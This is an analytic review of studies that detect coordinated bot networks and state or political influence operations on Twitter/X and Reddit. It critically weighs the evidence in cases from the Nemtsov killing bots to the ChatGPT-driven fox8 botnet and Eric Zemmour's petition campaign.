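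### The accounts found after Boris Nemtsov's killing

Boris Nemtsov, a prominent Russian opposition politician, was shot dead on 27 February 2015. Within hours, an American journalist noticed a group of Twitter accounts posting the same claim about the killing in the same words. The internet researcher Lawrence Alexander collected the accounts that had posted that phrase, then added their followers and the accounts they followed, which produced a network of 2,900 accounts (*Social Network Analysis Reveals Full Scale of Kremlin's Twitter Bot Campaign*, 2015).

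Alexander then looked for other reports of suspected pro-Kremlin bots, some from people who had posted screenshots and some from accounts that behaved like those already found. Starting from four such groups and expanding most of them in a similar way, Alexander found another 17,590 accounts. If no account appeared in both sets, the combined total is 20,490, the basis of the widely reported figure of nearly 20,500.

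In a reply to sceptics, Alexander described the network as "over 20,000 bots posting identical sets of pro-Kremlin statements". But many of the accounts were added to the collection because of whom they followed or who followed them, not because of anything they had posted. The collection could therefore have included a journalist monitoring the bots or a person who had followed one by mistake.

The follower ties are weaker evidence of coordination than they seem, because starting with a few accounts and adding their contacts produces a connected network, whoever the accounts belong to. Alexander found that the 2,900 suspected bots formed one dense network, while a comparison group of 11,282 ordinary users who had tweeted the word "and" fell into separate clusters. A fairer comparison would have started with a few football fans who had posted the same phrase and added their contacts too.

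The four later groups also formed a single network, which is more telling because Alexander had found them through different sources, and it makes some link between them likely. It doesn't prove Alexander's conclusion that one agency created them all, because bots from different sellers may follow one another to gain followers, as the suspected bots in the Crimean water crisis may have done.

The profiles are better evidence of automation:

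| Trait | First 2,900 accounts | Later 17,590 accounts | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time zone | 87% | 96% | 51% |
| Had never liked a tweet | 92% | 97% | 15% |

If no bot had ever liked a tweet, and real users in the first network behaved like the comparison group, these figures imply that roughly 91% of its 2,900 accounts were bots. Russian users might have had different habits from people who tweet in English, but even if half of them had never liked anything, the estimate would still be 84%. Alexander's claim that most of the accounts were bots therefore seems sound, although a few hundred may well have been people.

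The later accounts had also posted an average of 2,830 tweets each while almost never replying to or mentioning anyone. Some switched from Russian to English to post "RSS in offline mode", apparently an error message from the software that ran them. The message is strong evidence of automation, and because the error is unusual, the accounts that posted it probably used the same program.

Alexander also examined when the accounts were opened. According to the summary in *Latest posts by Lawrence Alexander from April, 2015*, many were opened on the same day, sometimes within hours of each other. Alexander (2015), in *The Curious Chronology of Russian Twitter Bots*, treats this as ample evidence of automation. But a shared opening date is weak evidence by itself in such a large collection, because 20,500 accounts opened at an even rate over five years would average about 11 a day. Stronger evidence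 would be days with far more openings than that, if Twitter as a whole did not also gain unusually many users on those days.

Shared software was a more selective clue in a later investigation described by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Nearly half of a group of retweeting bots posted through programs with names such as "slovoslav" and "rostislav", which did not seem to belong to any known commercial product. Searching for those names isolated 411 fake accounts. This network is much smaller than the one from 2015, but the evidence that its members belonged together is far stronger. The result also agrees with the New York University finding that posting software was one of the best signs of a bot.

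### Surges in Chinese-language spam

*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* followed a much larger set of accounts from May 2024 to March 2026. It used an archive of every post that X classified as Japanese, many of which were actually in Chinese. The researchers separated the two languages by looking for kana, the phonetic characters used in Japanese but not in Chinese. This gave them 1,065,150 mainly Chinese-language accounts with at least 13 posts each.

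They then looked for repeated text. A text counted as coordinated if more than three accounts posted it and at least one of them posted it more than three times. An account counted as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts. By this test, 734,173 accounts, or 69%, were coordinated.

Before comparing posts, the researchers removed emoji, links, user names and spaces. The most common text, which translates roughly as "an opportunity to make money", appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched exactly before the clean-up. The spammers had scattered emoji through the words, so a simple search for identical text would have missed nearly all of them.

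X had suspended 97% of the accounts labelled as coordinated by the time the researchers checked, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. This supports the classification, although X doesn't publish its reasons and also suspends accounts for other offences. The same test labelled 10.7% of Japanese-language accounts as coordinated in a single month. Some of those were probably spam, but people who mostly post common greetings could also be labelled as coordinated.

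The typical coordinated account made its first and last posts only 1.8 days apart, compared with about ten months for other Chinese-language users. That is too short to follow an account through a crisis, but new accounts kept posting slight variations on the same few messages. Researchers who want to observe this kind of operation over time therefore have to track its messages, and they need an archive that keeps posts after X suspends the accounts.

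The accounts were also created in quick succession, with a median gap of 8.9 seconds. Gaps are partly short because the collection is so large, but if all 734,173 accounts had been created at random times during the 23 months, the median gap would have been about 57 seconds. The much shorter actual gap suggests that the accounts were registered in batches.

The first of two notable surges in activity came on 13 November 2024, two days after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. It also came five days after X began to pay users according to how much engagement their posts received from paying subscribers. Someone who looked only at the week of the attack might have concluded that the accounts were trying to bury news of it.

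The researchers tested both explanations against the wording of the posts. Only three of the coordinated accounts' 207,534 written posts (0.001%) contained terms for the attack, compared with 0.316% of posts by other Chinese-language users. Terms related to X's payments appeared in 2.4% of the coordinated accounts' posts and 0.3% of the other users' posts. The surge therefore looks much more like an attempt to earn money than political censorship.

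That conclusion is tentative. About 78% of the coordinated accounts' actions in the period had no text of their own, mostly because they were reposts, and the word count left these out. Activity among other Chinese-language users also rose about sevenfold on the same day, while activity among other accounts hardly changed. X may have started to classify more Chinese posts as Japanese, in which case part of the surge would not be real.

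The second surge had no obvious cause. Daily posts from coordinated accounts jumped from 85,000 on 24 May 2025 to 953,000 the next day, and kept rising until July. The researchers found no matching event in China or Japan and no change in X's rules. Most of the texts had not appeared in April, but many were new versions of the familiar money-making offer.

A language model sorted the texts into categories, and political claims made up only 0.038% of the coordinated accounts' posts over the whole period, though that is still about 188,000 posts. The result is weak evidence about covert political campaigns in Japan, because the method was designed to detect crude repetition and excluded accounts that wrote mainly in Japanese.

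To find out whether anyone responded, the researchers examined 116,532 posts by coordinated accounts that had each received at least 1,000 reactions. Most of the reactions came from other coordinated accounts. Conversations were also short. The longest chain of reactions averaged 1.5 steps, compared with 4.0 for posts by other Chinese-language users.

Posts classified as offering illegal material were an exception, with about 41% of reactions coming from outside the Chinese-language population. The researchers traced this mainly to sexually explicit words, since human coders often disagreed with the model about what was illegal. The 41% is an upper limit because "outside" included Chinese-language accounts with fewer than 13 posts, and many disposable spam accounts may have been among them. The analysis also leaves out posts with fewer than 1,000 reactions, so it doesn't measure how often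 people reacted to ordinary posts.

### Whether bots weaken a protest movement

Studies that run for months can also examine what happens to a movement after bots have been active in it. In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) studied Twitter users who discussed the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. They sampled three two-day periods: early May, before the killing; 7–8 June, at the peak of the protests; and early September.

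The analysis focused on a core of 92,078 users, each connected by retweets or quotes to at least two others in the core. An account counted as a bot if its Botometer score was above 0.65 and at least one of several other classifiers agreed. This test is stricter than using Botometer alone, but much more lenient than the unanimous vote in the Russian studies. It labelled 55% of the core as bots, though a higher threshold reduced the share to as little as 42%.

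These figures are very high for the centre of a mass movement, and some of the accounts labelled as bots may have belonged to its most committed activists.

Li and colleagues measured cohesion in two ways. For 3,291 individual users, they calculated how many of each user's human contacts were connected to each other. For 642 tightly connected communities, they calculated what share of the possible ties between human members existed. They tested whether the change in cohesion between June and September was related to how many ties people had to bots in June.

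At first sight it did, for both users and communities. The table shows what happened to the estimates as the researchers allowed for other differences. A negative number means that more contact with bots went with a less favourable change in cohesion, and the two columns use different scales:

| Differences allowed for | Individual users | Communities |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.282 | −0.871 |
| Cohesion at baseline | −0.028 (not significant) | −0.894 |
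| Baseline cohesion and other characteristics | −0.040 | −0.705 |
| The same, plus opinion of the movement | −0.028 (not significant) | −0.691 |

For individual users, about 90% of the apparent effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for baseline cohesion. The remaining effect was so small that its statistical significance depended on which other characteristics they included. The result for communities was much more robust, although it shrank by about two-fifths when the researchers raised the bot threshold from 0.65 to 0.70.

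Li and colleagues also conclude that the damage was concentrated among supporters of the movement, but their estimates give this only limited support. For communities, the difference between supporters and others was not statistically significant at any of the three bot thresholds. For individuals it was significant, but mainly because more contact with bots was associated with an increase in cohesion among people who did not support the movement. The estimated decline among supporters was small. The difference was also no longer significant when the researchers counted only retweets about Black Lives Matter in all three periods, which left 714 users.

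The study can show only that bots and weaker cohesion occurred together, although its title states that bots weaken cohesion. A viral video, for example, might bring thousands of strangers and many bots into the same conversation for a weekend, and the strangers would drift apart afterwards with or without the bots.

The study's measure of change makes this problem worse. Li and colleagues describe their baseline as cohesion in May, before the protests, not at the peak in June. If everybody in a community was unusually active on 7–8 June, it would have had many ties between people and bots but also many ties between people, so its cohesion could fall further by September. Activists mislabelled as bots would add to the confusion, because ties to them would count as contact with bots.

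Bot removals by the platform could provide a better test. If Twitter had deleted the bots around some communities but not around similar ones, for reasons unrelated to the communities, researchers could have compared how well the two sets held together.

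## Whether detected groups are automated: bot scores and exposed operations

A group may leave more traces than a single account, but most of them show only that the accounts act alike. Researchers have tried to find out whether software runs the accounts by comparing coordination with bot scores and by studying operations that a platform had already exposed.

### Bot scores in the 2019 UK election

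Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, made this comparison using 11.3 million tweets from the month before the vote. They kept the 1% of accounts that retweeted most (10,782 accounts) and linked those that had retweeted the same posts, giving obscure posts more weight. They then removed the links gradually, from weakest to strongest. Accounts that were still connected when only the strongest 10% of links remained had a coordination level of at least 0.9.

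Four of the network's seven communities were broad camps: Labour, the Conservatives, the Scottish National Party, and people who favoured tactical voting against the Conservatives. The other three were small. One attacked Labour over antisemitism, one campaigned for women born in the 1950s whose state pension age had risen, and one opposed a retrospective tax called the loan charge. The loan-charge campaigners were the most tightly coordinated.

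Nizzoli and colleagues then calculated the average Botometer score of each community at each level of coordination. They found automation "almost completely uncorrelated" with coordination, and only the loan-charge campaigners had noticeably higher bot scores. (Their conclusion also says the Conservatives were more automated than Labour, which doesn't fit the results they describe.)

This is a good reason not to treat a high bot score as a sign of coordination, or the reverse. But the researchers go too far when they call the two "orthogonal". The sample contained only extremely heavy retweeters, which may have narrowed the range of bot scores. Few accounts were as alike as those in a crude botnet. Only six ties in the network had a similarity of 0.9 or more, so much of the "coordination" was probably the milder resemblance between supporters of the same party.

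### The follow-up on propaganda

In *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media*, Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues (2022) gave each of the same accounts a propaganda score. They joined each account's original tweets into blocks as long as a news article and ran them through a classifier trained on news. For each community, they tested whether propaganda rose or fell as coordination increased, and whether it correlated with the average bot score.

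| Community | Propaganda and coordination | Propaganda and bot score | Coordination and bot score (lowest possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical voters | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Attacks on Labour | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Pension campaigners | −0.90 | −0.96 | 0.74 |
| Conservatives | −0.75 | −0.69 | 0.04 |

The last column is a new calculation. The study doesn't report the correlation between coordination and bot scores, but the two correlations it does report put a floor under it:

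*r*(*C*, *A*) ≥ *r*(*P*, *C*) × *r*(*P*, *A*) − √[(1 − *r*(*P*, *C*)²)(1 − *r*(*P*, *A*)²)]

Here *P* is propaganda, *C* is coordination and *A* is the bot score. The formula applies if both published correlations cover the same levels of coordination. For the Labour, Scottish National Party and loan-charge communities, the floor is below zero and therefore uninformative.

This result and the earlier study's could both be right, even though a correlation of at least 0.74 among the pension campaigners seems to contradict the earlier study. Each data point is an average over all accounts above some level of coordination, so neighbouring points share most of their accounts and the averages change smoothly. If the average bot score rose from 0.20 to 0.22 in even steps, the correlation would be 1, although such a small rise would hardly matter. Hristakieva and colleagues report the size of the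 change in propaganda for each community, but not the size of the change in bot scores.

The researchers also interpret the same pattern in different ways. When bot scores rose with coordination among the tactical voters and the accounts attacking Labour, they took this as a sign of inauthenticity. When scores rose among the pension campaigners, they suggested that the activists might be using automation to boost their cause. Each reading is possible, but the distinction between the "harmful" groups and the "harmless" one then depends on the propaganda score. That score is a poor measure of intent, since the classifier labelled the tweet "I'm voting Labour for a million green jobs" as propaganda.

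### Why bot scores and coordination may not match

Inaccurate scores could hide a real correlation between automation and coordination. For example, the true correlation might be 0.6. If bot scores had a correlation of 0.5 with actual automation, retweet similarity had a correlation of 0.5 with actual coordination, and their errors were unrelated, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

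Human teams could produce the same result even if the scores were perfectly accurate. A paid team like the Kenyan one, which coordinates closely but uses little automation, can offset a botnet's high scores when scores are averaged.

Genuine activists can coordinate without automation by writing their own posts, but those who retweet all day may look like bots. In the British data, the loan-charge group had both the tightest coordination and the highest bot scores, so treating one as confirmation of the other would have meant mistaking angry taxpayers for bots. The comparison between bots and people also depends on how coordination is measured. In the Capitol riot data, suspected bots formed denser clusters than people did but had lower average synchronisation scores.

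Bot scores can't settle which explanation is right. For that, researchers need other evidence about who or what ran the accounts.

### Normal alone, alike together: the fox8 botnet

Bot scores can miss automated accounts, as they did with the fox8 accounts, which used ChatGPT to write posts. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found these accounts because the operator was careless. ChatGPT often refused forbidden requests with a stock reply containing the words "as an AI language model", and the bots tweeted some of these refusals.

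A search for the phrase returned 9,112 accounts, but most seemed to belong to people sharing the chatbot's answers. In a sample of 100 accounts, Yang and Menczer judged 76 to be human. Some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three websites, and a search for accounts with those links found the botnet's 1,140 members.

Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. They averaged 74 followers and 150 tweets, most were more than seven years old, and they mixed original posts, replies and retweets. Some posted stolen selfies. Botometer flagged almost none of them as bots at a threshold of 2.5 on its five-point scale.

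Their contacts with one another were much less ordinary. Each bot had about 14 followers within the botnet, with little variation, whereas follower counts among real people vary enormously. Replies were also about 12 times as likely between two bots as between two other accounts that had posted the phrase. Yang and Menczer used the shared links to choose the accounts, so the links are not additional evidence.

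They also tried to detect the machine-written text itself with OpenAI's detector, which did fairly well on equal numbers of bots and people, with an F1 of 0.84. But it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, and only a few of the 250 highest-scoring ones looked suspicious on inspection. Very short tweets were part of the problem. For example, "amen" scored over 60 out of 100.

However, whether a bot looks normal depends on the detection tool. The detector by Qiao and colleagues later scored about 94 out of 100 on fox8 while judging accounts individually. The scores for group methods may also overstate their accuracy. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* reports an F1 of 0.99 for matching accounts by retweets or posting times. But the human accounts in the dataset came from collections made years earlier, so they had little chance to retweet the same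 posts as the bots or be active in the same weeks. A method could score very well just by separating activity in 2023 from activity in earlier years.

### Matched text about the White Helmets

Sometimes a single account is easy to recognize as automated, and only its connection to other accounts is hidden. Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer (2020), in *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation*, studied over a million tweets about the White Helmets, Syrian rescue volunteers whom Russia and its allies had tried to discredit. About 42,000 accounts posted the tweets between April 2018 and March 2019.

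The researchers began with accounts that had retweeted the same source at least twice, each time within ten seconds of the original post. Many of them instantly retweeted popular news outlets such as Reuters and RT Arabic. These accounts were probably automated, but there was no reason to think the outlets controlled them.

Comparing the text of original tweets revealed more. Pacheco and colleagues connected two accounts if they posted text that was more than 70% alike within ten seconds. They found four patterns:

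| Pattern | Sign of automation in a single account | What the comparison revealed |
|---|---|---|
| A few hyperactive accounts with similar tweets | Suspicious enough for Botometer to flag | Which accounts belonged together |
| Many accounts sharing the same content, in changing combinations | None reported | The existence of the group |
| Accounts posting one headline for supposedly different news sites | Links from a posting service, often dlvr.it | Sites that were identical except for their names and addresses |
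| Accounts posting the same headline and the same link | Links from a service such as IFTTT, which posts according to preset rules | Simultaneous bursts of posts |

The study describes only the hyperactive accounts as detectable by Botometer. It gives no bot scores for the others, so it doesn't show that a classifier would have missed them. An account that posts all its links through dlvr.it is almost certainly using software, whatever its bot score. But examining one such account could not have revealed that a dozen supposedly different news sites were copies of each other.

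Pacheco and colleagues checked whether a newspaper's share button could explain the matches. For one widely shared headline, the text from the *New York Times* button appeared in eight tweets over 16 hours, with no two in the same minute. A day earlier, the text from the IFTTT group had appeared in three times as many tweets within one minute. The button is therefore an unlikely explanation for this group's matches, though the check covers only one headline.

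The fake news sites are strong evidence of deception. An account that automatically posts real *New York Times* articles may not mislead anyone, yet the study describes all of these groups as "manipulating online discourse". It also doesn't identify who ran them, so readers shouldn't assume they were the Russian campaign.

### How the takedown archives were made

For years, Twitter's archive of information operations was the main source of accounts with identified operators. Twitter suspended the accounts, attributed them to a state or another actor, and published their tweets. The archive grew to more than 141 datasets covering operators in 21 countries, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* (2023).

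It contained no ordinary users, so researchers had nothing to compare the operations with. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, added control accounts for 26 operations. For each hashtag that an operation's accounts had used, they searched for other accounts that had used it on the same day and collected up to 100 of each account's posts from that day. This gave them 303,000 control accounts with more than 13 million posts.

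The archive holds an operation account's whole history, including anything posted before it joined the operation, while most control accounts have only a few days of posts. In one operation attributed to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, this left an average of about 895 posts for each operation account and 40 for each control account. A detector could therefore separate the two sets partly by how much history each account has, which has nothing to do with manipulation.

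Some of the "ordinary" accounts in the control group may also be coordinated. Seckin and colleagues cite an operation that used the hashtag #crypto, which would bring cryptocurrency spammers into the control group. A detector that correctly flagged those spammers would be penalized for false positives. Operators who avoided hashtags may have no suitable control accounts.

A deeper problem is that the labels include only operations the platform caught. For example, a platform might catch 90 of 100 operations that reuse the same servers but only 10 of 100 that don't. A detector that recognises all the operations that reuse the same servers, and no others, would then find 90% of the labelled operations but only half of all 200.

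A Turkish case suggests that an archive can leave out many of an operation's accounts. In June 2020 Twitter published an archive of 7,340 accounts that it attributed to Turkey's ruling party. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) also examines 7,973 accounts that researchers had found live on the site and suspected of belonging to a Turkish operation. The suspicion may be wrong for some of them, but if it is right, a test that relies only on the archive would count thousands of operators' accounts as innocent.

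### The apps behind the posts

Each tweet in the archive has a label naming the app that sent it, such as "Twitter for iPhone". *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) uses these labels to examine 43 operations. An API, or application programming interface, lets outside software post, follow and retweet for an account. After the researchers filtered out rare and very common apps, 496 remained, which had sent about 21 million tweets.

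Developers name their own apps, and some chose names that hid automation. One app in a Saudi operation was named "Twitter for I phone 0". Another had the same name as Tweetbot, a well-known app, except that one letter was a Greek character that looks the same.

The 48 apps in the largest family were all named "erased" followed by a number, and they appeared in operations from a dozen countries. Pote and colleagues infer that somebody was renting out a posting service. But "erased" could also be a placeholder that Twitter gave to deleted apps, in which case it would not be evidence of a common owner. Better evidence is that some individual apps, with the same number, appeared in several operations. Even that may mean only that the operators were customers of the same business. Russian and Venezuelan accounts, for example, both used Twibble, a commercial tool for posting news feeds, without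 any sign that they worked together.

An account can be partly automated without its owner knowing, as happened with a family of online games. Players had complained that the games posted and followed people on their behalf. When researchers connected a test account to one of the games, the account followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four posts without any notification. A coordination detector might well group such players together, even though they had agreed only to play a game.

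The clearest case of central control was a set of apps used by Russia's Internet Research Agency, with names such as "HelperT" and "T-Support". Five apps ran through just 12 accounts and only retweeted, mixing real newspapers with fake local ones. Activity on four of these apps rose and fell in the same hours, with a correlation of about 0.75.

Pote and colleagues then tested whether app labels improve detection in the 26 labelled datasets. They started with five kinds of similarity between accounts: hashtags, links, retweeted users, retweeted posts and posting times. For each kind, they shuffled the data 1,000 times and kept only ties stronger than chance would explain. An account's score was the largest number of these kinds of tie it had with any single other account.

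Adding apps as a sixth kind raised the median AUC from 0.56 to 0.64 and improved the results for every operation except the Cuban one. The result is still poor, since guessing would score 0.5. Matching accounts by app also doesn't measure automation directly, because two people who both post by hand from the same unusual phone app would match too.

### Detecting an operation's accounts one at a time

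Two methods from 2026 do much better on known operations, and neither needs to compare suspected accounts with one another to find a network. *Behavior Change* turns an account's history into a string of letters, as the digital DNA method does, and splits it into sessions wherever the account paused for more than an hour. It measures how much each session differs from the next in actions and content, and summarises the differences in 20 numbers. A classifier then gives the account the label of the known accounts with the most similar numbers.

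| Test | Behaviour change (F1) | Best alternative (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 information operations, average | 0.88 | 0.76, matching posting times |
| fox8 botnet | 0.94 | 0.99, matching retweets or posting times |
| Mixed collections of bots and people | 0.86 | 0.92, Botometer |

Some bots in the mixed collections hardly changed their behaviour, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because someone had repurposed them. Most people fell between these extremes. Accounts in the same operation tended to change in similar ways, but the pattern differed between operations.

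That is a drawback for anyone investigating a new protest. The researchers tested each account with a classifier trained on all the others, including the rest of its operation. The 0.88 therefore measures how well the method finds more members of an operation that is already partly known. Some of the methods used for comparison were also weak. Half of the accounts in each test belonged to the operation, so flagging every account would have scored 0.67, higher than the average scores for matching hashtags (0.56) or retweets (0.53).

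In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied Reddit, where the Internet Research Agency's accounts joined discussions alongside ordinary users. For each of 12,064 users, 99 of them from the agency, they worked out a "policy", a set of probabilities for what the user does next in a given situation. The user might, for example, start a thread, comment on one, reply to somebody or wait.

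The best version had a macro-F1 of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for a classifier that read the users' text. The advantage was much larger for new accounts. With only three actions per account, the simplest version scored 91.4% and the text classifier 74.2%. The agency's accounts often started several threads first, while newcomers usually began by replying to other people.

The researchers call these accounts trolls, meaning that people ran them, though some posts came so close together that the operators may have used software. The method can therefore find members of an operation whether or not they are bots. But it was trained and tested on a single operation, so it might miss a team with different habits. It already missed three accounts that mostly replied to people, and the researchers saw nothing in their posts to suggest state sponsorship.

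Reddit had named 944 suspicious accounts, but 797 of them had no visible activity and others had too little. Schneider and colleagues also warn that Reddit's labels may over-represent tactics that are easy to detect automatically. Reddit may have flagged the three missed accounts by mistake, or it may have had private evidence against them, such as shared internet addresses or devices.

### From a cluster to an operator

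Even a correctly detected group doesn't come with its operator's name. An investigator has to show that one person or team controlled the accounts, then identify that person or team, and then find out whether somebody else gave the orders. Each kind of evidence has its own gaps:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| App labels on posts | The accounts used the same software | Unrelated customers may use one commercial tool, and names can be fake |
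| Website registration records | Who registered a site, and when | The owner may be hidden, and other people can share the link |
| Platform logs of logins, devices and internet addresses | The same equipment ran several accounts | Colleagues may share an office connection, and operators can disguise their location |
| Seized computers and phones | Account lists, instructions and payments | They may cover only one part of an operation |

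The three websites in the fox8 investigation were registered on 8 or 9 February 2023 and shared an internet address, so they very likely had the same owner, but the registration records concealed the owner's name. Evidence from an operator's own equipment can reveal who ran the accounts. In the South Korean campaign tested by Schoch and colleagues, the account names came from secret service agents' laptops, so nobody had to infer the agency's involvement from the tweets.

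### Eric Zemmour's petitions

Identifying the organisation behind a campaign doesn't always reveal who ran the accounts that promoted it. In *Amplifying Far-Right Voices*, Fourel and Gatewood (2022) investigated twelve online petitions that supported Eric Zemmour, a far-right candidate in France's 2022 presidential election, or promoted his themes. They worked for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation.

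A domain database showed that Les Amis d'Eric Zemmour, an organisation that was part of the campaign, had registered all twelve websites. Only the first two sites mentioned the organisation. The others called for, for example, a farmer's right to self-defence or an inquiry into President Macron's use of the consultancy McKinsey, and visitors could easily have taken them for independent initiatives. This is good evidence of deception, and it doesn't depend on any tweet.

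The tweets are harder to judge. Fourel and Gatewood collected 30,650 original tweets with links to eleven of the petitions, and found that 66% were posted within a minute of another tweet with the same link. They treat this "cross-posting" as a sign of coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

A popular petition would produce a high rate anyway. People posted the McKinsey petition 2,056 times on 2 April 2022, or once every 42 seconds on average. If the posts had arrived at random throughout the day, the chance of one following another within a minute would have been

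1 − e^(−60/42) ≈ 0.76

The petition's actual rate over the whole period was 75%. The period includes quieter days, when coincidences should be rarer, but real posts also bunch together in waking hours and after news reports, which would make them more common.

Volume can't explain the 79% rate for the petition about driving licences, which had only 691 tweets in six months. However, the measure also counts cases where an account follows its own post with another, and the 135 accounts that shared this petition posted it about five times each. Some supporters repeated themselves far more, including one account that posted the same text promoting Zemmour's candidacy 116 times in 40 minutes.

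Other details are more convincing. Samuel Lafont, the campaign's head of digital strategy, first posted the McKinsey petition on 1 April, and 100 accounts shared exactly the same text in the next 37 minutes. That strongly suggests a prepared message, but the campaign could have sent it to 100 real supporters. Lafont posted a tenth of all the original tweets himself, under his own name.

At least a few accounts seem to have been automated. One posted the same message 13 times in less than a minute. Many of the active accounts were created in December 2021 or January 2022, and at least half of the ten busiest of these met ISD's definition of a political bot. Fourel and Gatewood could not find out whether the campaign or someone else, such as a supporter with some programming skills, had set them up.

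The study nevertheless describes the sharing as inauthentic behaviour "orchestrated by the Zemmour campaign team". The evidence supports this for the websites and for posts by campaign staff, but not for every account that joined in. Login records from Twitter or a witness inside the campaign could have shown whether campaign staff also ran the bot-like accounts. A journalist, Vincent Bresson, did join the campaign's digital team undercover, and he reported on its work in Facebook groups and on Wikipedia.

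### What outside researchers can still obtain

ISD collected its data through Twitter's free academic access and CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for searching public posts. Both have since closed. X still sells access to posts, at a price that Pote and colleagues call extremely high for researchers. They add that X has removed the app labels and no longer offers the archive of information operations.

Researchers can still test detectors on older copies of the data, such as the 26 public datasets from Seckin and colleagues, which include the text, time and app name of each post. To protect privacy, the team replaced user names and links with codes and deleted locations. Each account or link always has the same code, which preserves the coordination network, but nobody can use the public version to look up who registered a website.

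In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms to study certain risks to society. The data could in principle include some of the records that connect accounts to an operator, although platforms can object to a request on grounds such as security.

The platforms do not control websites or their registrations. A team that found the Zemmour petitions today could still trace them to Les Amis d'Eric Zemmour in the same way, but it would have to pay X for the tweets and could not see which apps had sent them.
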